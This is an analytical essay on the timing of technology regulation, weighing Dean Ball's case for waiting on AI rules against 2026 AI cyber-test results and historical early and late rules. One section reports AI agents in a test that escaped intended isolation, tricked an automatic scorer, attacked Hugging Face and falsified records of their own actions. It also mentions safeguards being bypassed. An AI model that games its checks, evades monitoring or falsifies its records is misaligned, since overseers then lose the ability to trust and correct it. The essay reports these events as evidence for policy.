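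How much evidence to require depends on what a measure costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent a loss of B if the danger is real. It is worth adopting if the probability that the danger is real exceeds C/B. For example, using invented figures, a duty to report incidents might cost $10 million and prevent $200 million of harm, so a probability above 5% would justify it. A licensing rule that cost $400 million and prevented $1 billion of harm would need a probability above 40%. The required probability is higher if the cost can't be recovered and better evidence is due soon, because waiting would allow a better-informed decision before the money is spent. Nobody can estimate B precisely for a catastrophe, so the formula is mainly useful for comparing measures.

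### Ball's case for waiting

The American policy analyst Dean Ball made a detailed case for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. California was then considering SB 1047, which he thought was premature. He argued that if lawmakers waited until catastrophic risks were more clearly demonstrated, they could write a law that fit the most likely risks, and the federal government, which he considered better suited to the job than California, would probably step in. He added that he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if evidence of such risks came soon.

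Ball argued that waiting would be a mistake only if three things were all true:

1. AI models leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, meaning roughly $500 million of damage.
2. Nobody keeps those models under control. This could happen if a leading developer published a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which anyone can run it), if a company kept its model private but controlled it badly, if another developer soon published an equally capable model, or if a malicious group built one.
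3. Policymakers stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the first condition the most believable, because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. He doubted the second, since companies can watch how customers use a private model and cut them off, and he did not expect firms like Meta or Mistral to publish a model they knew was dangerous. He rejected the third because the US government had taken extraordinary control of the economy within weeks during the pandemic, and he thought it could seize an AI company's computers under existing law if it had to.

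Requiring all three conditions makes the danger look unlikely. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be under 3%. But they are more likely to occur together, since a sudden leap leaves less time both to control a model and to pass a law. Even a 3% chance can justify a cheap measure against a catastrophe. The third condition is also too narrow, because an alarmed government will still act too late if its rule takes three years to develop.

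### Whether models leapt from harmless to dangerous

The best public evidence comes from the cyber ranges of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

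AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into it in all 12 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models' cyber safeguards were off, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

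The jump looks smaller in a separate test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual hacking challenges. The success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but barely changed in evading detection. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

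These results can be reconciled because steady progress on separate skills can produce a sudden change in what a model can do from start to finish. If an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack about 52% of the time. These figures are rough because real agents can retry a failed step. A government that tracks only the separate skills may underestimate how close the danger is.

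Ball's first condition has held only in part. Cyber capability passed through visible stages, and there was some warning of the latest one. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out its top risk rating, "Critical", for the forthcoming Astra, after rating earlier models one level lower. But models advanced from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in only about eight months. All of these results measure what a model can do in a test, not the damage it would do in the world.

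### Whether developers kept control

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a clear failure of control by a company that kept its models private. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to trick the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

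Ball had argued that private companies could monitor their customers. In this case, the company lost control of its own agents during a test, with no customer involved. A law drafted in 2024 might well not have covered this kind of incident, which supports his view that waiting helps lawmakers write better-targeted laws.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. This matters for the case for waiting, which assumes that small, visible failures will come before large ones. The METR report gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. If future agents do this better, a clean record will be weaker evidence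 of safety.

Protection against misuse by customers has improved but still has gaps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to talk it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

Open-weight models are a different problem because their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. The most capable cyber models have consistently been closed, so the first of Ball's four routes has not occurred. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the leading open models it tested performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models'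 safeguards barely hindered the testing; when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers repeated the request.

AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, though, one able to beat Zero Energy would become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. That lag is shorter than the time even California's quick chatbot law took from introduction to taking effect. A government that starts writing a rule only when a closed model becomes dangerous would probably finish after an open model had caught up.

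The leading open models in AISI's tests came from Chinese companies, so Ball's confidence in Meta and Mistral is irrelevant. But he was right that an American state can do little about foreign developers. Their progress strengthens the case for better cyber defences and international agreements more than the case for a bill like SB 1047.

### How governments responded

Ball was right that governments would not be indifferent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing before release, and by the end of June the US government had gone much further.

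Anthropic had released Fable, a commercial version of Mythos with strict safeguards. Officials learned that someone had found a way around some of the safeguards and demanded that the company withdraw the model. Anthropic did not, and on 12 June the Commerce Department restricted access to both models. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the restriction applied to all foreign nationals and was so hard to comply with that Anthropic had to withdraw both models entirely. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*.

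The public still cannot judge whether the restriction was justified. Anthropic says the government gave it only a verbal account of a narrow weakness that other public models share, while David Sacks says the company refused to fix it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that there was no published threshold, technical finding or independent review. By then Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, had called for AI models to go through safety trials like those for new drugs, according to Lawfare.

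Ball himself was unhappy with the result. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that he described the White House's earlier intervention over Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In June, in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he compared the episode to a country with no drug regulator suddenly banning a drug, and said that policy had gone from implausibly lax to incomprehensibly strict within weeks.

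He had not become an advocate of early regulation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours after five months as a White House adviser, he said his big concern was that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement and so bring about the future it feared. The interviewer, Wiblin, also quotes him as saying that democratic governments are "meant to be reactive". By July 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI and was arguing that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development. That job is relevant when weighing his recent views, but the 2024 essay predates it.

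No catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 described had happened by December 2026, so waiting has not yet led to the harm the bill's supporters feared most. Supporters nevertheless feel vindicated, which goes further than the evidence. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, says the critics were wrong, and OpenAI, whose leaders opposed the bill, has since called for its milder successor to be strengthened, as Mission Local reports.

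But waiting has not brought the benefit Ball expected either. He thought strong evidence would lead to a well-aimed federal law. When the evidence came, the government reacted within weeks, but it had no agreed threshold and no procedure for checking what it had heard. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. This is a good argument for starting early on the means to judge evidence, but a weaker one for early prohibitions, which might have been aimed at the wrong thing.

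### Who produces the evidence

Ball's argument assumes that evidence of danger will appear if the danger is real. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that it often won't, because what researchers find depends on what they choose to study and what companies let them see. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks.

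The available evidence can understate AI risks for several reasons. Companies disclose selectively. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but subtle bias in how it describes people is harder to find. And an unprecedented harm leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. If each launch had a 10% chance of failing, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time, so such a record is weak evidence of safety.

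Industry also pays for much of the research. Casper and his co-authors cite a finding that a large majority of computer-science academics have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. Companies have reason to avoid creating evidence, because opponents in court can use an engineer's written warning against them. Some industries, including tobacco, have called for more research mainly to delay regulation.

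The Hugging Face investigation shows how this can happen even when everyone behaves reasonably. METR took no payment from OpenAI, had access to more than a thousand unredacted records and stands by its conclusions. But OpenAI invited the investigators and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. If a court upholds California's claim that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public, that would be a much clearer example.

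Casper and his co-authors are less persuasive when they set quotations about AI beside similar ones about tobacco and climate change and invite readers to guess which is which. Honest sceptics and self-interested companies both ask for more evidence, so the resemblance proves little. Companies can also have a reason to overstate risks, since warning about a model's dangerous abilities advertises how capable it is. A government that knows its evidence is biased has reason to get better evidence, but it still doesn't know how large the hidden risks are.

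Their practical conclusion depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them document their tests. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

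They also defend compute thresholds on this basis. If a threshold decides only who must register a model with the government, setting it badly means some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They call that risk practically negligible, which is probably right for registration. But it is too optimistic for heavier duties such as independent risk assessments, which cost more and could give the public false confidence if the assessors do poor work.

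### Rules that generate evidence

Casper and his co-authors were partly responding to a 2024 article by the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted strong evidence before any "highly committal policy". Casper's group complained that the article's proposals were too vague and that five of its authors had not disclosed their industry posts.

In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors, many of them from the earlier group, published a fuller version in the journal Science, this time with a list of industry ties. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to hold off regulation, and they argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it. They want governments to:

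- encourage developers to have models tested before release, and to publish the conditions of the tests, such as how much time and access the testers had;
- require major AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices;
- monitor the harm that AI does once people are using it;
- protect outside researchers from legal action when they probe models in good faith, since companies' terms of service often forbid the methods they need.

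They also emphasise marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This is a sensible check on exaggerated claims, because restricting a model that only repeats instructions that are easy to find online will achieve little. But marginal risk can be hard to measure before anyone has misused a model, so requiring proof of it for every rule would cause the delay that Casper and his co-authors object to.

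Despite the dispute over the 2024 article, the two papers largely agree. Both would require more evidence for restrictive rules than for transparency rules, and both call for outsiders to be able to check what companies report. The C/B formula also sets a higher bar for restrictions, because they can be expensive, while reporting rules are usually cheap. The papers differ more on how far to trust companies. The Science paper would encourage testing before release, while Casper and his co-authors think developers can be required to assess risks and to have outsiders assess them too.

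The Science paper also recommends agreeing in advance on what a government will do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous may still agree on the response. If the US government had decided before April 2026 how to respond to a dangerous cyber result, its officials would have had a plan to follow in June.

### A working test

Before postponing a measure for lack of evidence, a government can ask four questions about it.

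1. **What evidence would change the decision?** If no plausible result would, there is nothing to gain by waiting for one. Officials should write the answer down beforehand, because it is tempting to ask for more once the evidence arrives.
2. **Who could produce it?** If only the regulated company can, the government should ask for the underlying records and outside checks.
3. **By when?** The evidence has to arrive before the latest start date for the measure.
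4. **Will it exist without a rule that requires it?** If not, the government needs that rule first.

The table applies the questions to four uncertainties. The answers are judgements, and a government with better information might change them.

| Uncertainty | Evidence that would matter | Who could produce it | How soon | Without a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI break into well-defended networks alone? | Repeated success against active defenders | AISI, other testers and developers | Months | Probably, while developers cooperate |
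| How fast do open models catch up? | A lag shorter than defenders need to prepare | Anyone with the models and good tests | Weeks after a release | Yes |
| How often do companies lose control of agents? | A full count of serious incidents and their causes | Developers, and investigators with deep access | Weeks to months after an incident | Probably not |
| Do companion chatbots harm teenagers over time? | Worse mental health caused by heavy use | Researchers with company data | Years | Only in part |

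The case for an early reporting rule is strongest for loss of control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, thorough investigators need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Few companies will volunteer all of that after an embarrassing failure, and existing law may not require it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be poorly suited to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and that the EU's reporting duty also has important limits.

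A voluntary system has worked fairly well so far for cyber capability. A government could reasonably rely on it for now while preparing a rule in case developers stop cooperating. But the evidence goes out of date quickly, and AISI already needs a harder range than Zero Energy to tell the next models apart.

Teenagers' use of chatbots is the hardest case, because the evidence will take years and they are using the products now. Waiting for a definitive study would leave them unprotected in the meantime, so a legislature has to decide on weaker evidence, starting with low-cost duties such as having a protocol for users who mention suicide. If the evidence for any measure has not arrived by its latest start date, the government should decide with what it has.

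## What happened when technology rules came early

Governments have sometimes regulated a technology years before anyone knew how it would develop. Some of these rules are now famous mistakes, though the usual stories about them are not always accurate. Others worked fairly well, or hindered no one for decades.

### Britain's Locomotive Acts

The Locomotives Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, limited mechanically powered road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and help horses past. The popular explanation is that older transport businesses wanted to crush a competitor. The Independent blames lobbying by railways and horse-drawn carriage operators, and Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* attributes the Locomotive Acts to a wish to protect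 the railways from steam coaches.

The parliamentary debates give this little support. The vehicles at issue in 1865 were mostly traction engines, steam engines weighing up to 14 tons that hauled loads and worked ploughs. An Act of 1861 had given them legal recognition and fairer tolls. *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982) reports that this at first made their numbers grow faster. But the Act also let the Home Secretary restrict them wherever local people complained. The historian John Agnew describes how daytime bans spread from 1862, until in some districts a ploughing engine could not legally travel by day from one field to the next.

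The 1865 bill was meant to help by replacing the bans with two safeguards, lower speeds and the man on foot. In the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Second Reading*, the Earl of Hardwicke told the Lords that the bans had almost entirely stopped a valuable form of haulage. Lord Kinnaird, whose farms lay five miles apart, said he would have to give up his two engines if the night-time rule applied to him. Railway companies may have lobbied in private, but farmers and engine owners had also campaigned for a change in the law. They got only part of what they wanted, because Cambridge, Dover and several other towns soon imposed new restrictions.

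Parliament knew that the engines frightened horses and blocked narrow lanes, and the Home Secretary told the Commons of fatal accidents. It knew much less about which precautions would work. Hansard shows that MPs voted to have the man walk no more than 60 yards ahead of the engine. A peer objected that this would let him walk only five yards ahead, and the final Act required at least 60.

The rule was defensible for a 14-ton engine among horses, but it covered every vehicle not pulled by an animal, and twenty years later Germans invented the petrol car. Members of Parliament had already tried to revise the law. One argued in 1873 that better engines had removed many of the old objections (Hansard), and in 1878 Parliament dropped the flag requirement but kept the walking attendant and the speed limits. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) points out that, contrary to popular belief, the London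 to Brighton drive of November 1896 therefore did not celebrate the end of the flag. The minister in charge of the 1896 bill seems to have been mistaken too, since he told the Commons that someone still had to wave a flag.

In January 1896 a policeman in Kent stopped a man named Arnold, who was driving an imported Benz at about 8 miles an hour with nobody walking in front. His lawyer argued that no such vehicle had existed when the law was written in 1865. The court still ruled that the car was a locomotive, according to IET's *The Not Quite So Fast and the Furious*, and Arnold paid over £4 in fines and costs. That November a new Act exempted light vehicles from the old rules and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

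Historians disagree about how much the Acts harmed Britain. The economic historian James Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, argues that they markedly reduced the incentive to invent and gave entrepreneurs abroad a lead. The minister made a similar point to Parliament in 1896, saying that foreigners held the chief patents. Other historians think the law mattered little compared with British firms' attachment to traditional engineering. The law can't be the whole explanation, because Germany invented the car but was slow to develop it. Foreman-Peck counts 94 German makers entering the business between 1895 and 1904, against 322 in France and 334 in Britain. The first car reached Britain in 1888, so the Acts held cars back for at most eight years, and British firms entered in large numbers once Parliament changed the law.

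### The American ban on supersonic flight

An aircraft that flies faster than sound produces a sonic boom, a sudden change in pressure that people on the ground hear as a crack or thunderclap. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole route, over a strip of land tens of miles wide. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, causing about eight booms a day. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

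In 1973, three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States. A limit on sonic booms would have been more precise, but researchers could not identify an acceptable level, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency said at the time that it wanted to protect people from booms and did not object to speed itself. It offered special permits, partly so that applicants could show that future aircraft were quiet enough.

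The permits were sensible, but they covered only research and testing, so a manufacturer would have had to spend heavily on a quiet airliner in the hope that the FAA would later let airlines use it. The agency's work on supersonic noise between 1986 and 1994 dealt with noise around airports, and the agency withdrew its proposal because it wanted more research. In 2003 a modified American fighter showed that reshaping an aircraft could soften its boom. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead on supersonic rules, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered it to repeal the ban.

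The FAA proposed a replacement in June 2026. Under it, aircraft could fly at any speed as long as the boom reaching the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Operators could choose how to meet the limit, subject to the agency's approval. The president's order requires a final standard by June 2027, and Congress has been considering its own bill (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*).

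The timing doesn't fit very well with critics' claim that the ban killed supersonic travel by closing its most valuable market, flights between American coasts. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the final rule, although the FAA had proposed it in 1970 and the airlines may have expected it. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and oil prices roughly quadrupled within a year. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Ocean routes stayed open to supersonic aircraft, but nobody built a successor for those either.

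Without the ban on supersonic flight over land, a larger market might still have paid for a better aircraft, but we can't observe the designs that companies never started. The FAA's figures don't settle the question, because the $2.4 million or so it expects the new rule to save in permit processing leaves out any value from faster travel. The ban was probably right for Concorde, whose boom was too loud for regular flights over cities. The stronger complaint is that the ban stayed in place for decades afterwards, especially the 23 years between the 2003 test flights and the proposed replacement.

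### Rules for mining the deep seabed

In the 1960s, geologists and mining companies became excited about manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Many people expected commercial mining within a decade or two. Developing countries feared that a few rich states would take everything, and in 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind.

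The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, set rules for deep-seabed mining before the industry existed. A new International Seabed Authority would license mining and run its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private applicants had to survey two sites and give one to the Authority, and they might also have to sell their technology to the Enterprise. Production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, largely because of these provisions.

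The mining boom did not come, because metal prices fell and extracting nodules from several kilometres down proved very expensive. By 1990 governments were informally negotiating repairs to the treaty. By late 1993 they were short of time, because the Convention had enough ratifications to take effect within a year without most industrial countries. In July 1994 they adopted a second agreement, which overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict. It removed the compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and gave industrial countries more influence over the Authority's decisions. Most of those countries then joined, though the United States has still not ratified the Convention.

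It took 12 years to rewrite the rules, and little mining was lost in that time because hardly anyone could have made a profit. The main harm was diplomatic, because the Convention also covers shipping, fishing and territorial waters, and a dispute about a hypothetical industry kept major powers out of the whole treaty. Even the revised scheme was early, since the Authority was still negotiating detailed regulations for commercial mining in 2025.

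In *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists the seabed provisions among cases where international lawyers "jump the gun". But he also cites the failure of the Baruch Plan, after which effective nuclear controls took decades, as a reason to use a political opening while it lasts.

The seabed negotiators might have done better to separate the principle that no state could claim the deep seabed from the production limits and the Enterprise. The principle did not require a forecast of metal prices, and it has survived. The production limits and the Enterprise depended on a detailed guess about costs, technology and demand, and governments had to rewrite or postpone them.

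### Gene-splicing after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. Nobody had fallen ill from such experiments or knew how likely that was. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on terms for resuming them.

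The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned those terms into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and sorted the rest by presumed danger. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and often bacteria too weakened to survive outside them. An advisory committee could recommend changes.

NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them, and relaxed them much more over the next few years. By then specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Experiments in mice also found that a tumour virus was much less infectious when bacteria carried its DNA than in its natural form. Scientists could learn this because the guidelines had let most research continue under precautions.

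The guidelines hindered some research in the meantime. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to move its work to a British germ-warfare laboratory because the guidelines required very strict containment. Its rivals in California succeeded first, using an insulin gene they had built from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently. The guidelines sorted experiments by where the DNA came from, which turned out to be a poor guide to danger.

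The early promise of self-restraint probably helped prevent a stricter law. Members of Congress introduced several bills on gene-splicing in 1977, and none passed. But the guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and they did not apply to Soviet military laboratories. Parson thinks either good management or luck could explain why no disaster followed. The later experiments suggest a third explanation, that most of this research was never very dangerous.

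### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. The British government then asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and research with human embryos. In its 1984 report, the committee recommended allowing research, but only for 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a faint line called the primitive streak appears, marking the start of the body's layout, and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

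No laboratory could then keep a human embryo alive for close to 14 days, so the limit prevented almost nothing that scientists could do. Its immediate use was political, because a clear limit made it easier to defend allowing the research. Many members of Parliament wanted to ban the research altogether, and in February 1985 a bill to do so won a Commons vote by 238 to 66, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of parliamentary time. Parliament put the 14-day limit into law in 1990, and several other countries adopted the same limit.

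The capability arrived in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day rule. Scientists now say the rule keeps them from studying a period in which many pregnancies fail and some birth defects begin. In late 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days, which would require a new Act of Parliament. Researchers have also learned to grow embryo-like structures from stem cells. These are made without fertilisation, so a limit counted in days from fertilisation doesn't work for them.

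The 14-day limit hardly restricted science for 32 years. It began to hold back research in earnest only when the technology reached it, and by then people had come to see the number as a moral boundary. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to change the limit, but supporters would answer that a limit is of little use if it moves as soon as someone can reach it. Whether the limit was set too early therefore depends partly on whether it was meant to manage a risk or to settle what society would permit.

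### Blinding lasers and weather weapons

By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance. The Red Cross and human rights groups campaigned against them before any army had used them widely. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998.

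There is some evidence that the ban on blinding lasers kept armies from adopting them. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that same month, when the army was close to buying it. A Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser for export in 1995 and reportedly stopped making it around 2000. No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

But armies gave up little, since blinding lasers had modest military value and commanders had reason to fear them in enemy hands. The protocol still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily and lasers for aiming and range-finding, even though some of these can damage eyes at close range. The ban probably stopped a cruel but dispensable weapon from becoming common, but it is weak evidence that states would give up a weapon they thought decisive.

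The 1977 convention against hostile weather modification has a weaker claim to success. The idea had already been tried in war, when American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the monsoon and turn supply routes to mud. The convention bans only environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. No state has since shown that it can reliably steer storms or cause droughts in enemy territory, which probably explains the ban's good record more than the convention itself does.

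### Why some corrections came sooner

| Rule | What it fixed | Who could revise it | How far its effects could be undone | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive Acts | Design: crew, speed, man on foot | Parliament | Largely; many British firms entered after 1896 | 13 years to drop the flag, 31 to free cars |
| Supersonic ban | Speed, as a stand-in for noise | The FAA | Slowly; a new airliner takes many years | 53 years to a proposed replacement |
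| Seabed mining regime | Design of a whole industry | The states in the treaty | Largely; almost no mining was viable | 12 years |
| Gene-splicing guidelines | Containment for each type of experiment | NIH | Mostly; researchers could do delayed work later | 2.5 years |
| 14-day limit | A stage of development | Parliament, in Britain | Mostly, though knowledge came later | No change after four decades |
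| Blinding laser protocol | The purpose of a weapon's design | The states in the protocol | Fully; armies could resume development | None sought |

Most of these rules could be reversed without lasting damage, so acting early was less risky than it looks in hindsight. The supersonic ban's reversibility is the hardest to judge, because the ban itself is easy to repeal but engineers, suppliers and investors had decades to move on to other work.

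Agencies do not always correct their rules faster than legislatures or treaty conferences do. NIH fits the expected order, with agencies fastest and treaty conferences slowest, but the FAA took longer to correct its rules than diplomats in the 1990s took to renegotiate a treaty, even though it could have proposed a noise limit without waiting for Congress.

Whether the rule let the activity continue seems to have mattered more. Gene-splicing went on under the guidelines, so evidence about its safety accumulated, and thousands of researchers had a daily reason to ask for changes. Traction engines also stayed on British roads, and their owners kept pressing Parliament. The supersonic ban left no airlines flying supersonic routes over land that could gather evidence or complain about the rule. An outright ban can therefore stay in place after its justification is gone, even when the regulator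 is free to lift it.

Rules that specify a result usually stay useful longer than rules that specify a design. A limit on sonic boom pressure encourages engineers to look for quieter aircraft, while a limit on speed gives them no reason to. A.J. Mundella, a former minister, made a similar point in the 1896 debate when he asked MPs to leave speeds and wheel widths out of the statute so that the rules could change with the invention (Hansard). But a regulator can only limit a result if it knows how to measure it and where to set the limit, and in 1973 the FAA knew neither well enough. The gene-splicing guidelines also specified methods, but did little harm because NIH kept revising them. AI lawmakers are in a similar position when they use a compute threshold as a stand-in for danger. They can defend the threshold as long as they lack a better measure, but they should expect it to become less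 reliable as methods change.

### Harms that never happened

These cases are a poor sample of early rules. Writers remember the ones that look absurd or suit an argument, and nobody collects modest precautions that worked and caused no trouble. Counting famous failures would therefore make early regulation look worse than it is.

Within each case, a related bias makes a rule's burdens easier to identify than its benefits. The people it burdened can be named, such as Arnold with his Benz or the Harvard team with its insulin gene. But someone whom a rule saved from being trampled by a runaway horse in 1870 has no reason to know it, and neither does a Kansas family that a rule spared from hearing Concorde overhead. Supporters of a rule can exploit this difficulty by crediting it with preventing disasters that were never going to happen, as with weather weapons.

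Researchers can sometimes check whether an early rule helped by looking for projects that people abandoned because of it, which is the best evidence for the laser ban. They can also compare places with and without the rule, as Foreman-Peck does for cars, or test the feared mechanism directly, as biologists did with the tumour virus. Testing whether the man with the red flag prevented accidents would take accident records from roads with and without him, but historians have mostly studied the rule's effect on inventors.

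## What happened when technology rules came late

When a rule comes late, researchers can often count the victims, but usually only decades afterwards. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of such cases, points out that the costs of failing to act usually come later than the costs of prevention, so a legislature that compares the two at the time tends to underrate the harm.

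### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official wanted the service to run its own tests. According to Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, the director of the relevant division replied that the tests would take perhaps a year and that industry could supply the data. General Motors had no such data. It paid the federal Bureau of Mines for a study, and by late 1924 the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, a veto over what the bureau published.

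In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey laboratory died of lead poisoning and 35 others fell seriously ill. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. At a conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the harm would grow so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. But most of the health experts involved thought it unfair to ban the product without proof.

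Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of seven scientists had 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers examined. In January 1926, the committee's *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, by Howell, Chesley and colleagues, found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for the next 40 years General Motors and Ethyl conducted and paid for all the studies, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

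Some of the evidence was missing in 1926. Convincing proof that low exposure to lead reduces children's IQ came only in 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*. But it was missing until then partly because no independent researchers were looking for it. The industry's leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead was natural and harmless because he found it even in Mexican farmers who lived far from any factory. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that human activity had contaminated everyone, including the farmers Kehoe had tested. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry.

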